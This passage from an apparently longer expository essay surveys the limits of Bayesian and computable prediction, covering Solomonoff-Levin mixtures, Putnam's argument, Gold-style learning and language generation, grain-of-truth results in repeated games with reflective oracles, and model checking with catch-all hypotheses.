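Levin's machines read a stream of fair coin flips and print a stream of 0s and 1s, which they cannot erase. The probability that a machine gives to a string is the chance that its output begins with that string. For example, one machine reads a single flip. On heads, it prints 0s forever. On tails, it searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints 1s forever if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists. If it does, the probability that the output begins with 1 is one half. If it doesn't, the machine prints nothing on tails, and the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to only one half.

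Mathematicians call an assignment of this kind, whose probabilities may add up to less than one, a semimeasure. The machine's semimeasure is also semicomputable, which means a computer can approach each of its values from below. To estimate a string's probability, the computer runs the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds up the probabilities of the inputs that have so far produced the string. In the example, its estimate for the string "1" stays at 0 until the search succeeds and then jumps to one half. If the estimate is still 0 after a trillion steps, the computer can't determine whether it will ever change.

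Because a computer can list all machines of this kind, it can also approximate from below a weighted sum of all their semimeasures, called the Solomonoff-Levin mixture. Unlike the mixture of all computable processes, this mixture belongs to the class it mixes, since it is itself a semicomputable semimeasure. It also dominates every member of that class, which includes every computable process. Its forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities whenever the true process is computable.

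The same mixture arises from feeding coin flips to a single universal machine, which can imitate all the others. The flips spell out any particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs get more probability. Supporters see this as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. But the length of a string's shortest program depends on the machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that endless 0s may have a shorter program than ten 0s followed by endless 1s on one machine, and a longer program on another. After ten 0s, the two machines' mixtures can therefore make opposite forecasts.

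Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything to this result. The same class of mixtures arises if the inputs come from a biased coin, so that inputs of equal length can have different probabilities. The proof of convergence uses only the mixture's dominance over every computable process, which doesn't depend on giving simple processes more weight.

### Why the forecasts are out of reach

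The mixture seems to meet weaker versions of both of Putnam's conditions, but an agent needs the mixture's forecasts, which are harder to calculate than the mixture itself. The forecast of a 1 is the probability of the data followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the data. A computer can approach both probabilities from below, but the ratio of its estimates may go up or down as they improve.

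Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the forecasts aren't semicomputable, a result Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter published in 2015. Suppose a computer could approach every forecast from below. It could then search for a number of 1s after which the forecast of another 1 is above one half. The search must succeed because the mixture learns the sequence of endless 1s, and once the computer's approximation exceeds one half, the forecast must too. The computer writes down that many 1s and then a 0. It repeats the search from there, adds the 1s it finds, and writes another 0. Continuing this way, it generates a computable sequence in which the mixture gives infinitely many of the symbols a probability below one half. But the mixture learns every computable sequence, so no computer can approach every forecast from below.

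The forecasts are computable only in the limit. A computer can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and the computer can't determine when the estimates have settled.

Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam was right. To be universal, the mixture would have to be one of the possible forecasting methods and as good as any of them. It fails the first requirement because its forecasts fall outside the right class, even though its semimeasure belongs to it. Counting every forecaster that is computable in the limit as a possible method doesn't help, because Putnam's construction works again with the addition of an imaginary device that determines which programs will halt. Sterkenburg argues that some version of the argument also succeeds at every higher level of uncomputability.

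An agent that must forecast by a deadline faces the same problem in practice, because at some point it must stop improving its estimate. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the agent is a computable predictor, and Putnam's original argument applies to it. Otherwise, no computer can carry out the agent's method.

### An ideal to approximate?

Solomonoff argued that his mixture could still serve as a "gold standard" for methods that a computer can run. People often accept norms of rationality that no finite mind can satisfy, and try to approximate them. An agent could approximate the mixture by considering only programs up to a certain length and running each for a limited time. The result approaches the full mixture as these limits rise. On this view, as machine learning grows with faster computers, it might be gradually approaching the same ideal.

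Sterkenburg sets out this defence sympathetically but thinks the ideal gives almost no guidance. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and limits that make the method count as an approximation, so machine learning would fit the description whatever course it took. Every approximation is also computable and therefore lacks the universal reliability that made the mixture admirable. He says the ideal then offers little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

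*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that the defence undermines the usual answer to another objection, that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. Defenders reply that mixtures based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. But this theorem is about the full mixtures, which an agent couldn't use, and their computable approximations don't always come to agree.

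A limited mixture still has the usual regret bound, which is about 69 nats against any 100-bit program within the limits. This makes the approximation a sensible method, but every Bayesian mixture has such a bound, so an agent doesn't need the uncomputable ideal to get one.

### Predictors that may stay silent

Putnam's construction requires the predictor to answer at every step. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot drops this requirement. He assumes that the data form a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, and considers programs that read the symbols so far and either predict the next one or run forever.

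Belot reports that in 1975 Podnieks described a program of this kind whose error rate tends to zero on every computable sequence. The predictor uses a numbered list of all possible programs. After n symbols, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n side by side until one of them has reproduced all n symbols and produced one more, which becomes the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the program that produced it no longer fits the data, so the predictor never uses it again. It can therefore make only about 20 wrong predictions in the first million symbols. If program number N generates the sequence, the predictor always makes a prediction after the first 2^N symbols.

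Someone who tried to build a sequence by contradicting each of the predictor's predictions would at some point wait forever for the next one. Otherwise the sequence would be computable and the predictor would be wrong every time, which contradicts its vanishing error rate. But an agent that uses the predictor can't tell whether a slow answer will ever come. No such program can guarantee more than a vanishing error rate, because none makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence.

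The silence also lets this predictor learn a collection of sequences that no computable agent can learn by the simpler strategy of going through a list of sequences and using the first that fits the data. With no limits on computation, that strategy learns any countable collection, but a computable agent can use it only with a list that a computer can produce. Belot gives the example of self-describing sequences, which begin with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and which program number k generates in full. A method can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, then count the 0s and run program k, so it makes only one mistake. But no list that a computer can produce contains all the self-describing sequences, so no computable agent that works from a list can learn them all. This example depends on a coding trick, which Podnieks's predictor does not use.

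Computable Bayesians can match any of these predictors. For each predictor, Belot constructs a computable prior that always favours the symbol the predictor outputs. Both symbols start with a probability of one half. If the predictor outputs a symbol after k steps of computation, the prior raises that symbol's probability by 1/10^(k+1), so the probability is 0.51 after one step and 0.500001 after five. If the predictor never outputs a symbol, both probabilities stay at one half. A computer can calculate these probabilities to any precision without determining whether the predictor will ever output a symbol, because a very late output would hardly change them.

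If this Bayesian copies Podnieks's predictor, it favours the right symbol almost all the time but is never more than 51% confident. Its loss is at least 0.67 nats per symbol, compared with 0.69 for always assigning 50%. An agent that has to bet at long odds would gain little from such predictions.

Belot proves that his construction's lack of confidence is unavoidable for any computable prior. If a computable prior becomes ever more confident of the right symbol on every sequence in a collection, a computer can produce a list that contains them all. No such list exists for the self-describing sequences. A computable Bayesian can still favour the right symbol from some point on in each of them, but for any margin, however small, its probabilities fall within that margin of one half infinitely often on some self-describing sequence.

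Belot shows that no computable prior can eventually get every self-describing sequence right if it gives the computable sequences a total probability of one. An agent that is certain the sequence is computable should, it seems, assign that probability, so a Bayesian with a computable prior must also ignore this knowledge to learn every self-describing sequence. It is an open question whether a computable prior that gives the computable sequences probability one could at least have an error rate that tends to zero on all of them. Belot expects that it couldn't.

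His copying prior gives the first n symbols of any sequence a probability of at most 0.51^n, so it gives every individual sequence a probability of zero. The prior contains no grain of truth, whichever sequence is true, but the agent's best guesses can still be right almost all the time. An agent that only has to name the next symbol can therefore succeed without giving the truth a positive prior probability, even when the truth is a single computable sequence.

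### Identifying a process and imitating it

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked when an agent can identify a process, not just forecast its output. His learner sees the values of an unknown function one at a time, in any order that eventually covers every input, and guesses a program for the function after each value. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that no single algorithm succeeds for every function that a program can compute on all inputs.

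The obstacle is again programs that never return an answer. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, show that an algorithm can succeed if it has enough information about how hard the function is to compute. This can be a guarantee that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, or a rough count, given with each value, of the steps the computation took. In both cases the learner can set aside a program that runs for too long instead of waiting for an answer that might never come.

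Gold's results on languages show a different obstacle, which no amount of computing power removes. A language here is a set of strings. Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, describe the problem as a game in which an opponent picks a language from a collection the learner knows and reveals its strings one by one, eventually including all of them. After each string, the learner guesses the language without being told whether it is right. Gold showed that no learner can always succeed, even for simple collections such as the languages that machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

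An example with integers in place of strings shows why. Suppose the collection contains the set of all integers and, for each n from 0 upwards, the set of integers from −n upwards. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". (If the learner never guesses this, it fails on that language.) The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is the set of all integers. The learner fails because it changes its guess infinitely often, even though the true language was in the collection from the start.

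Johnson (2004) describes how this bears on the argument that if children are never told which strings are not in their language, they must have an innate ability that stops them from settling on too large a language. Many people consider Gold's theorem the precise form of this problem, though they disagree about what it shows.

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to produce a new string that belongs to the language. They proved that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, there is a method that makes only finitely many errors. In the integer example, the learner can always answer with one more than the largest number so far. That number is new and belongs to whichever language the opponent picked, even though the learner can't identify that language.

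This learner will never produce a negative number lower than those it has seen, even if the language contains every negative number. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that such a loss is usually unavoidable: for most collections, no generator in a large class can come to cover all the unseen strings of the language without also producing invalid ones. The class includes language models that produce text one piece at a time. If the learner also sees examples of strings that are not in the language, it can come to cover all the unseen strings without producing invalid ones, for every countable collection.

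Raman and Tewari find that some collections allow string generation but not label prediction, and others allow the reverse, so generation is not just an easier version of prediction.

These basic results on generation still assume that the true language is in the collection, since the opponent has to pick from it. In the integer example, the collection does not include the language of even numbers. If the opponent could reveal only the even numbers, the largest number so far would always be even, so the learner would answer with an odd number and be wrong every time.

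## Can an agent's hypotheses include agents like itself?

A learner might change its behaviour when another agent learns to predict it. In matching pennies, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose they play every day, and each believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Foster and Young (2012), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, first published in 2001, use a case like this to show how both players can be wrong. A rational player is certain to choose the better move given its forecast, unless the forecast makes the two moves exactly equal in value. So each player is certain to choose heads on some days and tails on others, depending on what has happened so far, rather than choosing heads with a fixed probability.

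A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move, or the probabilities of the possible moves, after every history of play. If a player considers some set of strategies for the opponent, the player's own best reply often lies outside that set. When both players reason this way, each often fails to consider the strategy the other is using. Adding the missing replies to the set may not help, because the players then have new beliefs and new best replies, which may also lie outside the set.

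### What a grain of truth achieves

Kalai and Lehrer showed what would follow if players could avoid this problem. Their players repeat a game forever, see one another's moves, and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. If each player chooses a best reply to beliefs that contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, the players eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

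Merging of opinions makes each player's forecasts nearly right, so the best reply to those forecasts is nearly the best reply to what the opponents will do. The players therefore reach an equilibrium by learning, without being told which one to play. But they need a set of strategies that contains its own best replies.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. For each round t, the set of strategies contains one that cooperates until round t and then defects forever. If the opponent defects before round t, this strategy defects from the next round on. The set also contains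 a strategy that never defects first.

Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, some best reply is in the set. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best reply is to do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to stop cooperating.

For example, suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob will defect from round 10 and a 10% chance that he will never defect first. Her best reply is to defect from round 9. This is worth 14 points to her from that round on, compared with about 13 if she waits for Bob to defect first. If Bob would never have defected first, he retaliates in round 10 and both defect forever. This is an equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Ann forecasts every later round correctly, but she never learns that Bob would not have defected first, because he would retaliate under both of her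 hypotheses.

Suppose the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, and Ann gives it her spare 10%. She should still defect in round 9, but in round 10 she should cooperate. She loses a point by doing so, but if Bob is playing tit-for-tat, he will cooperate in round 11, and she can then restore cooperation. Counting from round 10, her best plan is worth about 10.7 points, compared with 10 for defecting forever. But no strategy in the enlarged set behaves like this, because the original strategies never cooperate again after defecting and tit-for-tat never defects first. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

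### Conditions that cannot hold together

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state them roughly as follows:

1. Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' moves.
2. Caution and symmetry: if the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
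3. Purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
4. Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Matching pennies shows why these conflict. Suppose the first player's best reply to her beliefs is a deterministic strategy in the set. By symmetry, the set also contains a strategy that always makes the move that beats hers. If she faces this opponent, learnability means she comes to predict its moves, so a best reply would win nearly every round. But her strategy loses every round, so it wasn't a best reply. Putnam's construction against computable predictors works the same way. Randomizing might protect her, but purity ensures the set also contains a deterministic strategy close to her randomized one.

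Foster and Young prove a different impossibility result, which places no restrictions on the players' priors or on how they learn. They start with a game like matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their moves. They then add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. Each player knows his or her own payoffs but can learn about the opponent only from the opponent's past moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

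The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If both predict well, they can't both be certain to choose a particular move, because one of them would see that he was about to lose and switch. So at least one must randomize, which a rational player does only when both moves are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose losing is worth nothing to Bob, winning with heads is worth 1, and winning with tails is worth 1.03. He is indifferent only if he gives Ann a probability of exactly 1/2.03, or about 0.4926, of choosing heads. But his forecast depends on his initial beliefs and the moves so far, and there are only countably many possible sequences of moves. A payoff drawn from a continuous range therefore has probability zero of making him exactly indifferent under any of these forecasts.

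The proof is longer for players who care about the future, because they might use threats and promises that involve no randomizing. Foster and Young show that if these players predicted well, both would at some point have to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires payoffs that have probability zero.

Combined with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this means at least one player's beliefs must lack a grain of truth, however broad they are. An outside observer may still find the players easy to describe. In matching pennies, if each player best-responds to the other's past frequency of heads, those frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

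### An oracle that can answer at random

An agent can predict an opponent that is a computer program by running that program, but if the opponent's program also runs the agent's, neither finishes. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles as a way around this problem. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they cannot compute themselves.

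A program can query a reflective oracle about whether some program T, given a certain input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T can flip coins and query the oracle, even about itself. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If T might run forever without an output, the oracle treats the missing probability as though it were divided between the outputs 0 and 1.

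The random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. No other probability would work. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, and the oracle would have to answer no every time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can meet these requirements for all programs at once.

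Leike and colleagues use as hypotheses all the processes that a program with access to one such oracle can generate, including every computable process. Because the oracle fills in missing probabilities, even a program that may never answer gives a proper hypothesis. A program with the oracle can also calculate the forecasts of a Bayesian mixture over the whole class, so these forecasts belong to the class, unlike those of the Solomonoff-Levin mixture.

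The class also contains best replies. A program with the oracle can calculate the value of each move as precisely as it likes, but it might never discover that two moves are exactly tied. Instead, it can describe to the oracle another program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2,

where all values lie between 0 and 1. It then asks whether this probability is above one half. If heads is better, the answer is yes, and if tails is better, it is no. If they are tied, the answer may be random, but either move is then a best reply. A Bayesian player can therefore consider every strategy in the class, including those of other Bayesian players who do the same.

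This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program has a number, and this strategy never matches its move in the round with that number. The class also doesn't contradict Foster and Young's theorem, which concerns payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range. Such payoffs are uncomputable with probability one, because there are only countably many computable numbers. The oracle result covers computable payoffs, and for these the oracle's random answers can make two moves exactly equal in value.

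No computer can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a program could calculate the oracle's answer to whether that same program is likely to output 1, then do the opposite. Since the program makes no random choices, the oracle would have to answer yes or no with certainty, and either answer would be wrong. But Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. Their procedure keeps a table of approximate answers to the first k questions, and checks it by running the programs in those questions for k steps. If the table passes, the procedure extends it to more questions and greater precision. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each size of table has only finitely many possible versions, so every answer eventually settles.

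Leike and colleagues thought that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applied immediately, provided every player knew the game and that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say that the earlier paper didn't state or prove this result quite correctly. They give a full proof for repeated games and find that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future come to randomize at close to 50–50, although neither sets out to.

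All the players must consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles may give different answers when the rules don't determine one, so a player with one oracle might be unable to represent a player with another. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It seems to be the weakest part of the solution, because players who don't know one another's strategies still share, from the start, a source of answers to every question that their mutual reasoning leaves open.

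### When a wrong move might be irreversible

Kalai and Lehrer's players know what game they are playing. When an agent has to learn the game as well, a grain of truth ensures that it forecasts the results of its own actions well, but it may still choose badly. If it wrongly believes that an unfamiliar move would probably leave it with no reward forever, it will avoid the move and never find out that the belief is false. The agent in an earlier section that never tried the better lever had the same problem, but here the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

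Leike and colleagues construct such a case in matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by learning the other's pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to a trap, in which any departure from that player's routine brings zero reward forever. The second player wins a third of the time, so if he is patient, a probability above two thirds is enough to stop him from deviating, even if he would win every later round were there no trap. Both players are Bayes-optimal and both priors contain a grain of truth, yet play never approaches an equilibrium.

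An agent can escape by using Thompson sampling. It draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it draws again. Even if the second player gives the trap a probability of 90%, about one draw in ten will lead him to try something else, and he will find that nothing terrible happens.

If an agent uses Thompson sampling, the expected difference between its future reward and the best it could get from then on tends to zero for every process in the reflective-oracle class. If all the players in a game use Thompson sampling, then for any margin ε, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best reply tends to one. The players don't need to know the game, or even that there are other players. Wyeth and colleagues give fuller proofs and extend the result to players with any finite number of moves. They also point out that the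 players' prior probabilities must add up to one, which the weights in Solomonoff's prior don't.

The guarantee doesn't protect an agent from real traps. It compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has lost all future reward still meets it. Thompson sampling overcomes excessive caution by making the agent take risks, and the agent may well fall into a trap that is real. The players may also never learn how their opponents would have responded to moves they stopped making.

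### Agents smaller than their world

A reflective oracle lets agents reason about one another without an endless regress, but Demski and Garrabrant raise a separate problem of size. An agent that is part of the world can model the world in every detail only if it models itself just as fully. The self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

This argument rules out a complete inventory of the world more clearly than it rules out a correct description. A 1,000-bit memory can't have a different state for each arrangement of a world with 10,000 independent bits. But if a 500-bit program instead determines all 10,000 bits, the memory can hold the program. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be able to work out their consequences only roughly.

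Such an agent has the truth among its hypotheses but can't use Bayes' rule to test the truth if it can't calculate its likelihood. It could treat the results of unfinished calculations as uncertain too, and update its beliefs whenever it proves something. But Demski and Garrabrant note that no computable set of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A prior over mathematical claims therefore leaves out the truth as well, and the agent's beliefs can swing wildly as it proves more.

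They also describe a problem that more memory would not solve. If you are mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at your map and then build the road somewhere else, no map you draw can be right. They say reflective oracles solve such problems by randomizing, but note that agents using these oracles need unlimited processing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards including the agent in its own hypotheses. In most models, an agent predicts how its environment will respond to each action, but not which action it will choose. In this paper, the agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, so it also predicts its own actions. Its actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

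This changes what counts as a best reply. Suppose an agent playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability q. It expects 3q points if it cooperates and 5 − 4q if it defects, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7. Standard game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to rank actions by the outcome it would expect on learning that it had taken them. They therefore replace Nash equilibrium with a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to others' choices. They prove that their agents' play approaches such an equilibrium if the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of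 truth.

A reflective oracle and a prior that favours simple universes together supply the grain of truth. Universes with similar agents tend to have shorter descriptions, so the prior leads an agent to expect others to resemble it. Wyeth and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that is uncertain about its own future strategy. Earlier work on this agent assumed that its hypotheses included its strategy, but gave no class of hypotheses for which this was true. The reflective-oracle class provides one.

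These results answer Demski and Garrabrant's objection that standard theories keep the agent outside its world, and show that an agent can consistently have hypotheses about itself. But an agent with an uncomputable oracle is still not smaller than its world in the relevant sense. A real agent could only approximate the oracle, so it would be an ordinary program. In matching pennies, an opponent with enough extra computing time could run that program and exploit any departure from 50–50 in its play.

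## How can an agent notice that the truth is missing and make room for it?

Any agent that could exist leaves some processes out of its hypotheses, possibly including the true one. The agent can't tell from its posterior whether the true process is missing, because conditioning only compares its hypotheses with one another. To find out that they are all wrong, it has to compare them with the data in some other way.

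### Checking a model against the data

Gelman and Shalizi argue that good statisticians already notice when the truth is missing from their hypotheses and make room for it, although the usual philosophy of Bayesian inference doesn't allow for this. Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician first fits the model to get a posterior. She then draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. Finally, she picks some feature of the data and checks whether its real value would be unusual among the simulated ones.

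Suppose the agent whose hypotheses are biases of 0.3 and 0.6 has seen 100 tosses, of which 50 were heads. It is now almost certain of 0.6, so nearly all its simulated tosses come from a coin with a 60% chance of heads. Simulations of 100 tosses have 60 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. The real count is 2.0 standard deviations too low, and only about 3% of the simulations have so few heads. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the agent is even surer of 0.6, but the count is 6.5 standard deviations too low and only about one simulation in ten billion has so few heads, which shows that 0.6 is wrong.

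The agent can run this check without having thought of 0.5 or any other alternative. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as Mercury's orbit revealed problems with Newtonian theory before anyone had a replacement.

Some Bayesians see no role for such tests. The statistician Mark Schervish argued that anyone willing to consider models outside the hypothesis space should enlarge the space and update over all of it. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct, and that a prior over all the models compatible with our knowledge would be too unwieldy to use or interpret. Schervish's advice helps only an agent that already has an extra hypothesis in mind.

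A failed check can also suggest what is missing. In a study of American voting, Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which each state had its own overall leaning, but income had the same effect on voting everywhere. Graphs of the survey averages against the model's curves showed a poor fit. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states like Mississippi than in rich ones like Connecticut. After the 2008 election they tried to include ethnic groups, and the new model also failed, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

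In another study, on the redrawing of electoral districts, the standard model assumed that redistricting shifted every state's partisan bias by the same amount. A graph showed that this was wrong. Under the revised model, the main effect of redistricting was instead to reduce partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

### What a passed check leaves open

A model can pass a check and still be false. Gelman and Shalizi borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Passing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a particular error only if a model with that error would probably have failed.

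An agent could reject its model whenever the number of heads is at least two standard deviations from the expected number. If the coin is fair, the 0.6 model still passes this check about 46% of the time after 100 tosses, so a pass means little. After 1,000 tosses it almost never passes, so a pass would be strong evidence against a fair coin. But if the true bias were 0.59, a typical run would take about 9,600 tosses to reach two standard deviations. The check also gives false alarms, since a coin that really has a bias of 0.6 fails the 100-toss version about one time in twenty.

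The result also depends on which feature the agent checks. Suppose the agent has 0.5 on its list and the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. After 100 tosses there are exactly 50 heads, the average number for a fair coin. But if the agent counts how often a toss differs from the one before, it finds 99 changes where a fair coin would give about 50, which is 10 standard deviations too many. An agent that doesn't suspect a pattern in the order of the tosses may never think to count the changes.

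Some errors have no effect on the data, so no check can find them. An earlier section described an agent that forecast a signal perfectly while favouring the wrong hidden state. That agent would pass any check on the signal. Gelman and Shalizi point out that modern Bayesian models contain many quantities that nobody can observe, and that a model can still be criticised for them after passing every possible check.

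Some statisticians assume from the start that their model is false, and use checks to find the particular errors that would spoil the conclusions they care about. An agent can therefore reasonably keep a false model that fails only in ways that don't matter for its purpose.

### Setting probability aside for the unknown

An agent whose model fails a check can learn more slowly from the data, as SafeBayes does, but this doesn't add any new hypotheses. To add one, the agent needs to decide how much probability to give it and where to take that probability from.

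In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists spread their probability over the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and keep some back for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of these is true. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, its probability comes from the catch-all's share.

Bayes' rule also needs the catch-all's likelihood, the probability that the data would have if none of the listed hypotheses were true. This is an average over all the hypotheses that nobody has thought of, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the coin agent starts with 0.45 on each of its two biases and 0.1 on the catch-all, then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. The catch-all's probability would rise to 0.63 if it consisted entirely of the fair-coin hypothesis, fall to zero if it consisted of hypotheses that rule out what happened, and rise almost to one if it consisted of a hypothesis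 that predicted this exact sequence. The agent can't choose among these answers without saying what is in the catch-all, and then it would no longer be a catch-all. Gelman and Shalizi argue that even if someone could calculate this likelihood, adding "none of the above" would generally change the posterior substantially.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed several ways around this in 2016, which Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, set out and test. The "vocal" agent keeps the catch-all in its calculations but writes symbols for the numbers it doesn't have. If τ is the catch-all's prior and x(e) its likelihood, then the posterior of a listed hypothesis h is

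P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / [S + τ × x(e)],

where S is the sum of prior times likelihood over the listed hypotheses. The agent can still compare two listed hypotheses, because the unknown denominator cancels. But it can't put a number on its belief in either of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide add that if τ has no definite value, it is unclear whether it sets any limit on what the agent can give to new hypotheses.

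The "silent" agent drops the catch-all and makes only conditional claims, such as "if the truth is on my list, the bias is almost certainly 0.6". When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent gives it any posterior p and multiplies the probabilities of all the others by 1 − p. Sterkenburg and de Heide defend this agent against the objection that, without unconditional beliefs, it is hardly Bayesian any more. They answer that it is close to statistical practice, where people routinely calculate probabilities under a model without claiming that the model is true.

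Wenmackers and Romeijn worried that the silent agent has too much freedom, since it can choose the new posterior without regard to the data it has already seen. They therefore combined the two ideas in a hybrid agent, which normally makes conditional claims but takes the prior of each new hypothesis from the catch-all. Sterkenburg and de Heide assume that the catch-all's prior is a definite number, which limits how much prior the agent can give to new hypotheses. The agent then calculates the posterior it would have had if the new hypothesis had been on the list from the start. Suppose the coin agent has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses and adds the fair coin with a prior of 0.05, half of the catch-all's prior. The data then raise the fair coin's probability to 0.46.

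### When new hypotheses keep arriving

Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether these agents are sure to learn the truth once someone has proposed it. The agents are sure to learn it if the proposals eventually stop, because each agent is then an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth. But nobody knows when the true hypothesis has been proposed, so people may go on proposing others forever.

The silent agent can then fail easily. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of heads, and the agent's list includes this hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.2. Even if the agent gives the true hypothesis the remaining 0.8, it forecasts tails with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, when the right figure is 0.1. Nothing in the agent's rules stops this from happening infinitely often.

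The hybrid agent seems safer because it can give new hypotheses only the probability left in the catch-all. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent starts with probability 0.5 on the fair coin and 0.5 on the catch-all. The first new hypothesis gets half of the catch-all's probability, the second gets half of what remains, and so on. The twentieth gets a probability of only about one in two million.

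However, people usually devise hypotheses after looking at the data. Suppose that each new hypothesis gives probability one to the exact sequence of tosses so far, a 90% chance of heads on the next toss, and a 50% chance on every toss after that. If the agent adds the first such hypothesis after ten tosses, its likelihood is 1, while the fair coin's is 1/1,024. The new hypothesis then leads by 512 to 1, and the agent's forecast of heads on the next toss jumps to nearly 90%.

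The twentieth new hypothesis can do the same if it arrives at least 30 tosses after the nineteenth. Over those tosses, the likelihood of every other hypothesis falls by a factor of several hundred million, which more than makes up for the new hypothesis's small prior. If the gaps between arrivals keep growing, each new hypothesis does the same, and the agent's forecasts never settle at 0.5, whatever sequence of tosses occurs.

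This happens even though the fair coin keeps its prior of 0.5 throughout. The grain-of-truth guarantee limits the total excess loss of a single mixture over the whole sequence, but the hybrid agent forecasts from a different mixture after each arrival. Its latest mixture gives the past a high probability only because it includes hypotheses fitted to the past, which the agent didn't have when it made its earlier forecasts. Each arrival leads the agent to forecast 0.9 for a fair toss, which adds about 0.51 nats of excess loss on average, so the total is infinite over infinitely many arrivals.

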